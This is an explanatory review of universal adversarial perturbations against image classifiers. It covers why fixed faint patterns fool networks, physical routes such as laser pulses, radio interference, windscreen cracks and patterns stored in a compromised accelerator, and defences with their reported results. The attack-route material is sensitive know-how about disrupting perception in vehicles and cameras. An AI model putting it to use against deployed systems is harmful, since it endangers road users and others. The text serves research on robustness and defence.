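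LeNet is a small network, and there is less evidence for ImageNet. Cross-sections of CaffeNet's boundary curved strongly along the computed pattern but were nearly flat along random directions. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that a curved boundary is not in general easier to reach than a flat one, since that depends on its distance. Researchers have observed a link between curvature and vulnerability in neural networks, but it need not hold for every classifier.

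Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that moving a picture either way along one of the curved directions raised the score of one particular label, almost regardless of the starting picture. For example, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to a picture of a deer made a CIFAR-10 network label it a frog. Moving pictures of frogs along directions with the opposite curvature made the network stop labelling them as frogs. The networks also relied on these directions to classify ordinary pictures, so Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing them must reduce accuracy. On this view, the geometry of the boundary and the network's learned features are two descriptions of the same thing.

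### Dominant labels and strong features

In 2016 experiments on GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each label to the label that most of its pictures received after the pattern was added. The arrows led to a few dominant labels, although the algorithm did not target any particular label. The researchers guessed that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

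In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) optimised a pattern so that the network's output for picture plus pattern matched its output for the pattern alone. On VGG-19, one such pattern, which changed each value by at most 10 levels, made the network answer "common iguana" for 92.9% of test pictures. On three other networks the figure was between 77% and 85%, each with a different dominant label. In VGG-19's early layers, the responses to the altered picture resembled those to the original picture, but in later layers they gradually came to resemble those to the pattern. Because the pattern was optimised to produce this result, the experiment proves that such patterns exist, but not that every universal pattern works this way. The network also doesn't entirely determine the dominant label. When Ye and colleagues used COCO pictures instead of ImageNet ones, VGG-16's label changed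 from "sock" to "church".

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) describes the pattern as the signal and the picture as the noise. The researchers compared the 1,000 raw scores that VGG-19 gives to a picture, to a pattern, and to the two added together, using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. With a universal pattern designed to produce the label "sea lion", the scores for the sum correlated with those for the pattern and hardly at all with those for the picture. With a perturbation made for that one picture, the scores for the sum correlated mainly with those for the picture. A universal pattern with no target label also influenced the scores for the sum more than the picture did, but its dominance was weaker.

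If pictures are only background noise, the attacker's choice of pictures should hardly matter, and patterns computed from COCO pictures did work almost as well as those from ImageNet. However, plain white images and random noise gave worse results, so real pictures contribute something that a generic background does not. The features also seem largely specific to each network. A pattern computed on VGG-16 made that network label 83% of pictures "sea lion", compared with 14% for VGG-19 and 0.01% for ResNet-152. The pattern still changed ResNet-152's label on 37% of pictures.

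*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports the result that fits this account least well. The researchers gave each training picture a random label and added a perturbation aimed at that label, so that only the perturbation connected picture and label. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with their true labels. The network reached 74.5% accuracy when each picture had its own perturbation, but only 23.2% when the perturbations were universal. Guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks.

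Patterns that work on many images look more meaningful to a person than perturbations made for single images. When magnified, they show shapes like birds and dogs' heads. They also keep some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas single-image perturbations lose theirs after about eight pixels. The patterns therefore contain features, in the sense of shapes that strongly trigger a label, but these features are poor evidence of what real members of the category look like.

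### Fine detail

One explanation for how such a faint pattern can outweigh the picture involves spatial frequency, the number of times brightness rises and falls across the picture. Smooth shading has low frequencies, while edges and texture have high ones. Most of the variation in brightness in a photograph is at low frequencies, with comparatively little at high ones.

The best experiment in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) uses hybrid pictures, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. To a person, a hybrid looks more like the low-frequency photograph. At one cut-off between low and high frequencies, VGG-19 correctly classified 16% of photographs from their low frequencies alone and 23% from their high frequencies alone, so neither part was much more informative.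 But when shown the hybrids, the network gave the high-frequency photograph's label 16% of the time and the low-frequency photograph's label only 0.9% of the time.

Universal patterns fit this preference. Forcing a pattern to be smooth weakened it considerably, while removing its low frequencies only reduced its fooling rate on VGG-19 from 94.4% to 90.1%. A pattern aimed at "red panda" was also less effective on categories with fine repeated texture, such as peacocks, than on plain categories, such as washbasins.

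The paper concludes that universal patterns able to fool a network on most images are strictly a high-frequency phenomenon. Other researchers had found that adversarial examples in general are not, but they mainly studied perturbations made for single images, so both findings can be true. A more serious weakness is the paper's broad definition of "high". The cut-off in the hybrid experiment is about 12 cycles across the image, so even a stripe pattern that repeats every 18 pixels is above it. The range above the cut-off includes fairly coarse outlines as well as fine texture.

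Sensitivity to high-frequency perturbations does not seem to be the whole cause, because universal patterns also fool vision transformers, which are less sensitive to them. Shao (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found this lower sensitivity and also found that transformers learn fewer high-frequency features than convolutional networks. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports that universal patterns succeed around 90% of the time on both kinds of network when the attacker computes the pattern on the target itself. Transformers were better at resisting patterns computed on other networks. The patterns computed on the transformer that resisted them best were also the smoothest, which suggests that the optimisation finds whichever frequencies a network responds to.

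### What the early layers amplify

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignored labels and boundaries altogether and looked at a single layer inside the network. If fᵢ(x) is the output of layer i, then for a small pattern v

fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x) ≈ Jᵢ(x) v,

where Jᵢ(x), the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input value. They searched for the pattern that, within the usual limit of 10 levels, makes this change as large as possible over a batch of pictures. Such a pattern is a singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, in a generalised sense that allows different norms for the input and the output. The matrix for one layer of VGG-19 and 64 pictures would take up about 30 terabytes. The program therefore never stores it, and only multiplies trial patterns by it and by its transpose until the pattern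 settles.

The best pattern made from just 64 pictures fooled VGG-19 on 60% of 50,000 test pictures, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. Layers near the input generally gave better patterns than later ones, and many of the patterns looked like collections of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of different designs all begin by detecting edges, so edge-like noise disturbs them all. That would also help explain why a pattern made for one network can fool others.

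Amplification does not fully explain why these patterns work, because the layers that amplify most do not yield the best patterns. In VGG-19, a layer with a singular value of 785 gave the 60% pattern, while layers with values of 1,275 and 3,064 gave 33% and 52%. These values are not strictly comparable because layers differ in the scale of their outputs, but a large disturbance inside the network evidently does not always change the label.

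In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) tested the method on transformers, using 256 pictures. The patterns fooled the transformers ViT-B and DeiT-B on 26% and 31% of pictures, compared with 34% to 50% for ResNet and DenseNet convolutional networks. A variant that alters only 5% of the pixels reached 52.5% on ViT-B, but it changes those pixels far more strongly, so the rates are not comparable. A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches, and the pixels this variant altered formed a rough grid along the borders between them.

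### Errors in random noise

Ford and colleagues found that the nearest error usually lies about where a flat boundary would put it. Their prediction uses the share μ of noisy copies of a picture that the classifier gets wrong, and the standard deviation σ of the noise in each pixel value. The predicted distance is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so σ = 0.1 gives the distance of 0.23 in the earlier example. The prediction was close for most pictures on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy pictures.

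There are exceptions. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error labelled "miniature poodle" at distance 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. On handwritten digits, one network trained to resist small perturbations became better at resisting them but no better at handling random noise.

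The formula's main weakness as an explanation of universal patterns, however, is that it applies to one picture at a time. It gives the distance to the nearest error but not the direction, and two pictures could have equally close errors in unrelated directions. It therefore complements the work on normals and curvature, which concerns the directions that pictures share.

The experiments supporting these accounts all used classifiers with a fixed list of labels. CLIP has no such list, so "dominant label" would have to mean something like a region of the embedding space towards which a pattern moves most images. The Jacobian account would need the least change, because it doesn't involve labels and an image encoder has layers like any other network.

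## How a fixed pattern can enter a real camera image

Researchers computed the patterns described so far and added them to picture files. A classifier in a car or a security system gets its pictures from a camera, so a pattern must come from the camera itself or enter the picture elsewhere between the scene and the classifier. Every digital camera adds a faint constant pattern of its own.

### What the sensor adds

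A camera sensor is a grid of light detectors, one for each pixel. Each detector collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. Small manufacturing differences give each pixel its own offset (the number it gives in the dark) and gain (how much the number rises for a given amount of light). In many sensors, the pixels of a column share a converter, so an error in one converter shifts the whole column and leaves a stripe. People notice such stripes four to five times more easily than differences between single pixels, according to *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020).

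*Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (Lizzana, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of these differences in a 46-megapixel sensor that may fly on space telescopes. With a cap on the camera and almost no exposure time, the pixels gave an average value of 195 on a scale of 4,096, and the offsets formed visible columns. Under even light, the pixels' responses varied by no more than 1.3%. At a brightness of 200 out of 255, that is less than three levels, well below the 10 levels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed for their universal perturbations, though cheaper sensors may well vary more.

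A common model, used for example in *Infrared Image Deconvolution Considering Fixed Pattern Noise*, describes the measured value of a pixel as

y = a · x + b + n,

where x is the light, a the gain, b the offset and n random noise. The noise n changes from picture to picture. The gain and offset stay the same, and their differences between pixels make up the sensor fixed-pattern noise.

The pattern is therefore fairly easy to remove. An engineer covers the lens, takes many pictures and averages them. This nearly cancels n and leaves a dark frame containing each pixel's offset. Averaging pictures of an evenly lit surface then gives a flat frame, from which the engineer can work out each pixel's gain. To correct a new picture, the camera subtracts the dark frame and divides each pixel by its gain relative to the average pixel.

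Suppose one pixel has a gain of 1.02 and an offset of 200. Its dark frame value is 200. Under an even light of 2,000 units, its flat frame value is 1.02 × 2,000 + 200 = 2,240, so the engineer can work out the gain as (2,240 − 200) / 2,000 = 1.02. Later the pixel receives 1,000 units of light and 3 units of random noise, and it reads 1,223. The corrected value is

(1,223 − 200) / 1.02 ≈ 1,003.

A neighbouring pixel with a gain of 0.99, an offset of 190 and no random noise would read 1,180 in the same light, which the correction would change to 1,000. The correction reduces the difference between the two pixels from 43 to 3, and the remaining 3 is random noise.

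The accuracy of the correction depends on the calibration. Heat also releases charge in the sensor, which adds to the offset over time. In the sensor that Lizzana and colleagues tested, this charge added about 2.6 units per second at 35°C. That is negligible in an exposure of a hundredth of a second but adds about 26 units in ten seconds, so the dark frame should have the same exposure time as the picture.

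Some pixels cannot be corrected this way. The most common defect is the hot pixel, which reads too high even in the dark. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) explains that the excess grows with exposure time and the camera's ISO setting, which amplifies the signal. Software can replace a bad pixel with an estimate from its neighbours, but this fails if the neighbours are bad too. *FixPix* (2023) reports that commercial image processors are not equipped to find or correct such clusters. Defects are rare in a good new sensor, though. The sensor described above had fewer than 40 among its 45 million pixels.

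### Whether sensor noise misleads classifiers

The little direct evidence mostly suggests that ordinary sensor noise does little harm. In *Seeing into Darkness*, Chen and Perona (2016) ran one of the few experiments that varied fixed-pattern noise on its own. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures in very dim simulated light, then varied how much the pixels differed in gain, which had minimal effect. They attribute this to the network using very few photons, so the result may not carry over to bright pictures, where random noise matters less. They also did not simulate column stripes.

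In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci added simulated stripes (banding), dead pixels and random noise to street photographs and tested six car detectors on them. They scored the detectors by average precision, which falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that are not there. Two kinds of banding and as many as 500 dead pixels lowered the scores only slightly. The largest drop was from 88% to 84%, for a detector built on ResNet50. Random noise lowered the scores more, and they fell steadily as the noise grew stronger. In a driving simulator, a car steered by a neural network had 4 collisions in 150 runs with clean images, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding.

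Even a few defective pixels can lower accuracy in a tiny picture. Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020), in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, imitated dead, stuck and hot pixels by changing one to five pixels at random positions in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. For two of the three defects, average accuracy on both collections fell steadily as more pixels were changed. But the digit pictures are only 28 by 28 pixels, so five pixels are 0.6% of the picture, about 8,000 times the share of defective pixels in the telescope sensor.

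*KS(conf)* (2018) tested the classifier NASNetAlarge on ordinary photographs with up to 100% of their pixels turned black or white at random. The classifier grew less confident as the share rose to 60%. At 100%, when nothing of the photograph was left, it was more confident than on normal pictures and always answered "window screen". This resembles the dominant labels of universal perturbations, but no working sensor has nearly that many damaged pixels.

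Harm from fixed patterns is more plausible in infrared cameras, because their pixels differ more and the differences change over time. *Estimating temperatures with low-cost infrared cameras using deep neural networks* (Oz, Sochen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the pattern in low-cost thermal cameras changes with the temperature of the camera itself, so a correction stored at the factory can be wrong on a hot day. *A Method of Sky Ripple Residual Nonuniformity Reduction* reports that in cooled infrared cameras, a pattern reappears when the scene is outside the range of the calibration, for example as ripples across a cold sky, and drifts slowly over time.

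The same paper states that these ripples seriously disrupt the detection of targets in the sky, and *Adaptive Guided Filtering and Spectral-Entropy-Based Non-Uniformity Correction for High-Resolution Infrared Line-Scan Images* makes a similar statement about stripes. Both statements serve to motivate a correction method and are not measurements of a classifier's errors. Robustness tests have not supplied that measurement either. *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark for infrared object detection, uses corruptions such as random noise, blur, snow and fog, none of which reproduces the stripes of an infrared sensor. A convincing test would add dark and flat frames from real infrared cameras to the pictures and count how many labels change.

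### Pulsed light

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the sensor's rows one after another. If a light flickers faster than the camera takes pictures, some rows record a flash and others do not, so the image has horizontal stripes, even though people looking at the light see only its average brightness.

In *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, Stein and Stern (2023) aimed a pulsed laser at a laptop camera that was photographing a coffee mug in a dark room. They had optimised the pulse timing to fool ResNet50, which mislabelled the mug in 85% of 254 trials. By their calculation, a bystander more than 5° away from the line between laser and camera would not notice the light. A stronger setting raised the success rate to 98% but widened that angle to 15°.

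The laser and the camera were not synchronised, so the stripes landed in a different place in each picture and were not strictly a fixed pattern. Stein and Stern therefore had to optimise the pulses to work at any position. The stripes were also bright enough to hide whole bands of the picture. Stein and Stern report no comparison with randomly timed pulses, so hiding parts of the mug may by itself account for much of the effect. The physical test involved only one object and one network, though simulations with other objects gave a similar success rate of 90%.

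Earlier researchers lit the whole scene with modulated light instead. That needs more power and careful aim, and people can see the extra light.

### Electromagnetic interference

Radio-frequency signals can disturb a camera's circuits without any light. The camera sends each row of the picture as a separate packet of data, and interference can make packets go missing. The software then treats green values as red or blue in some rows, which produces coloured stripes.

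Experiments with real interference are expensive, so Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, wrote a program that imitates the stripes. They checked it against 100 pictures that other researchers had rephotographed under real interference at three strengths. A range of object detectors lost about as much precision on the imitations as on the real images, and the losses rose in the same way as the attack got stronger. The difference in losses was not statistically significant, though that does not prove the two are equivalent.

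They then applied the program to 10,000 street photographs and tested three driving networks. In clear weather, the network YOLOP had a mean average precision of 75.5% on traffic objects without stripes. This fell to 64.8% with one to six stripes, 43.8% with seven to twelve, and 25.5% with thirteen to twenty. The other two networks did about equally badly. The stripes had less effect on marking the drivable part of the road, where YOLOP's score fell only from 91.3% to 80.7% at the highest strength. A road is a large area, so a network can probably fill in a damaged strip from the rows around it, whereas a few stripes can completely cover a distant car.

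Nobody had optimised these stripes against the networks. They cause errors by damaging the image heavily, unlike a universal perturbation, which works because of the direction in which it changes the image.

### Marks and cracks on the glass

A scratch or crack in front of the lens stays in the same place from picture to picture, like a universal perturbation. For *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari mounted a camera beside a coin-sized crack in a real windscreen and ran the detector YOLOv8 on the video. In one frame the detector missed a car behind the crack, and in another it reported an object that was not there. The crack could also raise the detector's confidence, in one example from 0.75 to 0.92 for a car.

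For a larger test, they laid pictures of cracks, some photographed and some from a physical simulation, over standard photographs. The table gives average precision in percent, counting only objects behind a crack.

| Photographs and detector | Object | No crack | Photographed cracks | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 25.6 | 69.7 | 17.8 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Truck | 12.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
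| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Car | 59.0 | 50.7 | 57.7 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Pedestrian | 66.5 | 54.3 | 26.0 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Truck | 62.0 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Car | 80.4 | 70.1 | 56.8 |

Cracks usually lowered the score, but by very different amounts. The pedestrian score rose from 25.6% to 69.7%, which is hard to believe as a real benefit of broken glass and makes the other KITTI figures less trustworthy too.

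Ceccarelli and Secci found that most of their scratch and dirt overlays changed the scores of most detectors by less than 5%. In their driving simulator, however, a broken lens was among the faults that caused the most failed runs. Evidently, a vehicle can fail to stay on its route even if its detector still finds most cars in single pictures.

An attacker can also design the mark. Prabhakar and colleagues describe earlier work in which a translucent sticker placed over the camera made a classifier give wrong labels. Of the physical methods here, this is the closest to a universal perturbation, because the pattern is crafted and affects every picture. However, a sticker so near the lens is out of focus, so it can add soft spots of colour but not fine detail.

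### The camera's processing

Before a classifier receives a picture, the camera's image processor fills in missing colours, reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts brightness. Each of these steps can weaken or strengthen a pattern. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) relied on this in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, where they searched for a small change to the raw sensor data that would produce a chosen wrong label after one camera's processing but leave the label unchanged after other cameras' processing. The search needed gradients, which real image processors do not provide, so they trained a neural network to imitate each camera's processor.

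Although all the cameras used the same classifier, the attack succeeded against the targeted camera 92% of the time. A version aimed at a particular lens succeeded 90% of the time. Testing the classifier alone can therefore give the wrong result for the complete system. Each perturbation was made for an individual picture, so the experiment doesn't show that a single pattern could target one camera in the same way.

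### Tampering between sensor and chip

The remaining route is to add a stored pattern after the camera has produced the image. Many devices run their neural networks on an accelerator, a chip built for the multiplications these networks need. In *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021) proposed that malicious software or a compromised chip could store a universal perturbation and combine it with each picture just before the network's first layer. They demonstrated this on several networks in a joint simulation of the software and hardware, not on a finished device.

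The attacker would need administrator rights or a role in making the chip, but not the target network's weights, since a pattern from another network may transfer. Someone with that much control could change the labels instead, but the pattern would help conceal the attack because the camera's picture looks normal in any check that comes before the accelerator.

### How physical patterns differ from digital ones

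*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes digital attackers, who can set every pixel, from physical attackers, who control only objects and conditions around the camera. A digital pattern therefore lines up exactly with the pixel grid. A pattern that enters earlier is subject to any geometric changes the camera makes to the picture.

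Investigators can identify the camera that took a picture from the gain differences of its sensor, so forensic research gives some idea of how well a faint pattern survives a camera's processing. In *SPN-CNN*, Kirchner and Johnson (2020) compared the noise in ordinary JPEG pictures from ten mobile devices with each device's known pattern. With a standard noise filter, the median correlation was between 0.02 and 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match. The wrong camera gave about 0.00001, so a faint trace of the pattern survives compression. Lens correction and image stabilisation are more disruptive because they move the pixels, and investigators have to realign the picture before they can find the pattern. Park and colleagues found that a universal perturbation keeps some of its effect when it shifts sideways. Stretching and bending are likely to weaken it more.

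Resizing weakens fine patterns further. Shrinking the 5,456 rows of the telescope sensor to the 224 that many classifiers accept means averaging blocks of about 24 by 24 pixels. This reduces errors that vary independently from pixel to pixel by a factor of about 24, and a single hot pixel at full brightness changes its block by less than half a level out of 255. Errors shared by a whole column shrink by a factor of only about 5 (the square root of 24), because averaging down the column does not cancel them. Stripes are therefore the part of sensor noise most likely to reach the classifier.

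An attacker can compensate for these losses by making the pattern stronger, but then it becomes visible. Cavey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers photographed prints of altered pictures, and the subtler alterations tended to lose their effect. The stripes from lasers and interference survive because they are far stronger than 10 levels. A person would see them in the picture, but a self-driving car may use its camera images without anyone checking them.

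| Route | Same pattern in every picture? | Visible in the picture? | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern added to the picture file | Yes | Hardly | Access to the files before classification |
| Pulsed light | No, the stripes move | Yes | A clear line of sight to the camera |
| Electromagnetic interference | No, the stripes vary | Yes | A transmitter near the camera |
| Sticker or crack | Yes, while camera and glass stay in place | Usually, as a blur | Contact with the lens or glass |
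| Pattern fitted to one camera's processing | No, one per picture in the tests | Hardly | Control of the raw data or the scene, and examples of the camera's output |
| Pattern stored in the accelerator | Yes | Not in the camera's own output | Administrator rights or a compromised chip |

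## Defences against fixed noise patterns

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the first defence in 2016, on the network VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations for it and then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on altered data. Each training picture had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten patterns, scaled to the smallest strength that would fool the network on that picture. After five passes through the training set, they computed a new pattern for the fine-tuned network, with the usual limit of 10 levels. It fooled the network on 76.2% of test pictures, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning. They repeated the procedure with ten new patterns, and the rate was 80.0%. Further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. The fine-tuning also slightly increased the error rate on clean pictures.

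The variety of universal patterns probably explains why training against them achieved so little. Suppose that ten training patterns are at right angles to each other and that a new pattern has a normalised inner product of 0.1 with each, the upper limit in the 2016 comparison of five patterns. Then only 10 × 0.1² = 10% of the new pattern's squared length lies in directions that the network has trained against. A second round of training with ten new patterns covers a few more directions, but the network may become vulnerable to the first ten again because they are no longer in the training data.

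The fine-tuned network would probably have looked much safer if the researchers had tested it with one of the ten old patterns. An informed attacker knows about the defence and computes the pattern on the defended system. Tests with patterns that predate the defence give only weak evidence about what such an attacker can do, and several of the published results below rely on them.

### Cleaning the picture first

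Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, left the classifier unchanged and put a second network in front of it. This Perturbation Rectifying Network takes a picture and outputs a cleaned copy of the same size. The defence processes each new picture as follows:

1. The rectifying network produces the cleaned copy.
2. The program subtracts the copy from the original, which leaves whatever the network removed.
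3. A detector splits this remainder into spatial frequencies and decides whether it looks like a crafted pattern.
4. If it does, the classifier receives the cleaned copy. Otherwise it receives the original.

The defence includes a detector because cleaning an unaltered picture can lower the classifier's accuracy by 1–2%. To train the rectifying network, Akhtar and colleagues attached it to the classifier and adjusted only that network's weights, until the classifier gave the altered pictures the labels it had given the clean ones. The 2016 algorithm was too slow to produce 250 training patterns, so they computed 25 patterns for each classifier and each norm, kept five for testing, and mixed the other 20 at random to get the 250.

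The reported "defence rate" is the accuracy on a set of pictures, half of them altered, divided by the accuracy on the same pictures when all are clean. On ImageNet, with a limit of 10 levels, the rate was 96.4% for GoogLeNet, 95.2% for CaffeNet and 92.2% for VGG-F. These figures overstate how well the networks handle altered pictures. If the defence does no harm to the clean half, a network that got every altered picture wrong would still score 50%. On the same assumption, GoogLeNet keeps about 93% of its normal accuracy on altered pictures, and VGG-F keeps about 84%. This is still a large recovery, because the patterns fooled the undefended networks at least 80% of the time.

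A rectifying network trained for one classifier partly protected the others, with defence rates between 74% and 94%. The detector was less reliable with unfamiliar patterns. When it had trained only on patterns with an ℓ2 limit, its accuracy on GoogLeNet's ℓ∞ patterns fell from 98.5% to 81.3%.

Akhtar and colleagues did not test their defence against an attacker who knew about it. The rectifying network and the classifier together form one large network with its own gradients, so anyone with both sets of weights can run the usual attack algorithms on the pair. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this could produce stronger attacks, and they recommend keeping the defence secret. They also expect stronger patterns to be easier to detect, but they give no experiment to support this. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) gives some reason for doubt,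 noting that attackers who know about a cleaning network have easily defeated similar defences, at least with perturbations made for single pictures.

### Training against one shared pattern

A fixed set of patterns goes out of date as the network learns to resist it. Adversarial training avoids this by recomputing the attack while the network trains. In the per-image form, every picture xᵢ gets its own perturbation vᵢ, and training looks for the weights w that solve

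min over w of (1/N) Σ [ max over ‖vᵢ‖ ≤ ξ of L(w, xᵢ + vᵢ) ],

where L is the loss and N the number of pictures. Shafahi and colleagues use a single pattern v for all of them:

min over w of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ξ of (1/N) Σ L(w, xᵢ + v) ].

The two formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. In the first, the attacker chooses a new pattern for each picture, and in the second, the attacker must use one pattern for all pictures. The attacker in the first formula could choose the same pattern every time, so the first loss is at least as large as the second. Per-image training therefore also protects against universal patterns, but it prepares the network for a stronger attacker than necessary. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) found that this protection is strong but considerably reduces accuracy on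 clean pictures. The method proposed in the paper minimises a quantity closer to the second loss.

The shared pattern also reduces the computation needed for training. A common per-image method takes seven gradient steps to find each image's perturbation and then discards it. Shafahi and colleagues keep one pattern throughout training. For each batch, the program updates the weights once and then the pattern once, which takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. In a faster version, the program calculates both updates from the same pass through the network, which adds almost no computation.

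The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 levels. They computed a new universal pattern for each trained network from its weights, so they tested each network against an attacker who has access to those weights.

| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | Accuracy with a new universal pattern (%) | Approximate cost (ordinary = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 1 |
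| Per-image, one step | 91.4 | 51.0 | 2 |
| Per-image, seven steps | 87.3 | 86.1 | 8 |
| Universal | 93.5 | 91.8 | 2 |
| Universal, low-cost | 93.5 | 86.1 | 1 |

Universal training did better than the seven-step method on both measures, with about a quarter of the computation. Accuracy on clean pictures fell further on ImageNet, where the limit was 10 levels. AlexNet's accuracy with a new pattern rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% with a new pattern. Shafahi and colleagues report 74.4% for a hardened ResNet-101, compared with 7.2% for an ordinary one under attack, but they give no separate figure for clean pictures. These results are still notable because nobody at the time could train an ImageNet network to resist per-image perturbations of 10 levels.

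The defence protects only against shared patterns, so an attacker who can compute a new perturbation for each picture would defeat it. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked the universally trained CIFAR-10 network this way, its accuracy fell to 17.2%. A variant that used a different rule for updating the pattern had resisted universal patterns almost as well, but its accuracy fell to 2.6%.

None of these experiments involved CLIP. Training its image encoder in the same way would require a loss that needs no labels, such as the distance between a picture's embeddings with and without the pattern. This looks feasible because the attacks on CLIP already optimise a similar quantity, but the encoder would also have to stay useful for every task that depends on it.

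### Repairing the features that a pattern exploits

Universal patterns seem to work partly by triggering a few strong features that drown out the picture. Some defences therefore intervene inside the network. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measure how far a few neurons dominate a layer. They turn the layer's outputs into shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to one, using the softmax function, and calculate the entropy

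H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

If four neurons have shares of 0.25 each, H is 1.39. If one neuron has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H is 0.17. In a late layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the average entropy was 7.1 for clean pictures and 5.6 for pictures with a universal pattern. The early layers showed little difference.

Democratic Training uses the entropy in a late layer to repair a trained network. For each clean picture, the program finds a small change, at most 10 levels per value, that makes this entropy as low as possible. It then fine-tunes the network to give the right label to both the clean picture and the low-entropy copy. The defender doesn't have to compute any universal patterns and needs no more than 5% of the training set. On one graphics processor, a repair took 19 minutes on average.

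Sun and colleagues tested seven networks on five collections of pictures, mostly with targeted patterns. On average, the repair reduced the success rate, which is the share of pictures from other classes that receive the attacker's chosen label, from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy on altered pictures rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by about two percentage points. Patterns from four other algorithms were no more successful against the repaired networks.

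However, the attacker in these tests had computed the patterns before the repair. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues computed new ones on six of the repaired networks, and the average success rate was 23.6%, with a range from 5.8% to 40.9%. ResNet50 is a typical example of the difference:

| ResNet50 on ImageNet, limit of 10 levels | Success rate (%) | Accuracy on altered pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
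| Before the repair | 71.4 | 13.4 |
| After the repair, old patterns | 0.2 | 61.7 |
| After the repair, new patterns | 11.5 | 48.0 |

The repaired network classifies about 71% of clean pictures correctly, and a new pattern lowers that by 23 points, although few pictures receive the label the attacker wanted. The repair makes the attack much weaker, which is a fairer description than Sun and colleagues' claim that the repaired networks are robust to informed attackers.

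There is less evidence on untargeted patterns, which only have to change the label. Old patterns of this kind still fooled the repaired networks on 30% of pictures, down from 91%, and fooled VGG19 on 56%. The paper gives no fooling rate for new untargeted patterns on the repaired networks, a figure needed for comparison with the 76.2% from 2016.

Another experiment in the appendix casts some doubt on the explanation behind the method. Sun and colleagues designed patterns that mislead ResNet50 without lowering the entropy. At one setting the entropy was 7.07, almost the same as for clean pictures, and the patterns still succeeded 76% of the time on the unrepaired network. A universal pattern therefore does not need low entropy to work. The repair still reduced the success of these patterns to below 1%, so it must do more than correct low entropy. They seem to have computed these patterns on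 the original network too, so they may not have tested an attacker who controls the entropy and uses the repaired weights at the same time.

They also compared their method with several others. The table gives the averages they report, apparently all for patterns computed on undefended networks.

| Defence | Success rate (%) | Accuracy on altered pictures (%) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
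|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 2.8 | 69.3 | −2 |
| Fine-tuning on ten known patterns | 22.3 | 47.6 | 0 |
| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1 | 46.8 | −2.2 |
| Clipping feature norms | 55.9 | 15.0 | −7.3 |
| Suppressing feature norms | 62.3 | 14.9 | −1.3 |
| TRADES | 2.2 | 81.6 | −11.0 |
| DensePure | 1.0 | 80.2 | −12.1 |

Selective feature regeneration inserts small extra units into the network and trains them to turn vulnerable features into resistant ones. The training uses 25 universal patterns and 2,000 synthetic ones. Sun and colleagues needed more than 40 minutes to compute one universal pattern with the 2016 algorithm, so computing 25 would take almost 17 hours. Their own repair of the same network took under 10 minutes. Clipping and suppressing feature norms both limit the overall strength of a late layer's response. Both methods were designed to counter patches, which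 are small but conspicuous areas of noise that provoke very strong responses. That may be why they hardly help against a faint pattern spread over the whole picture.

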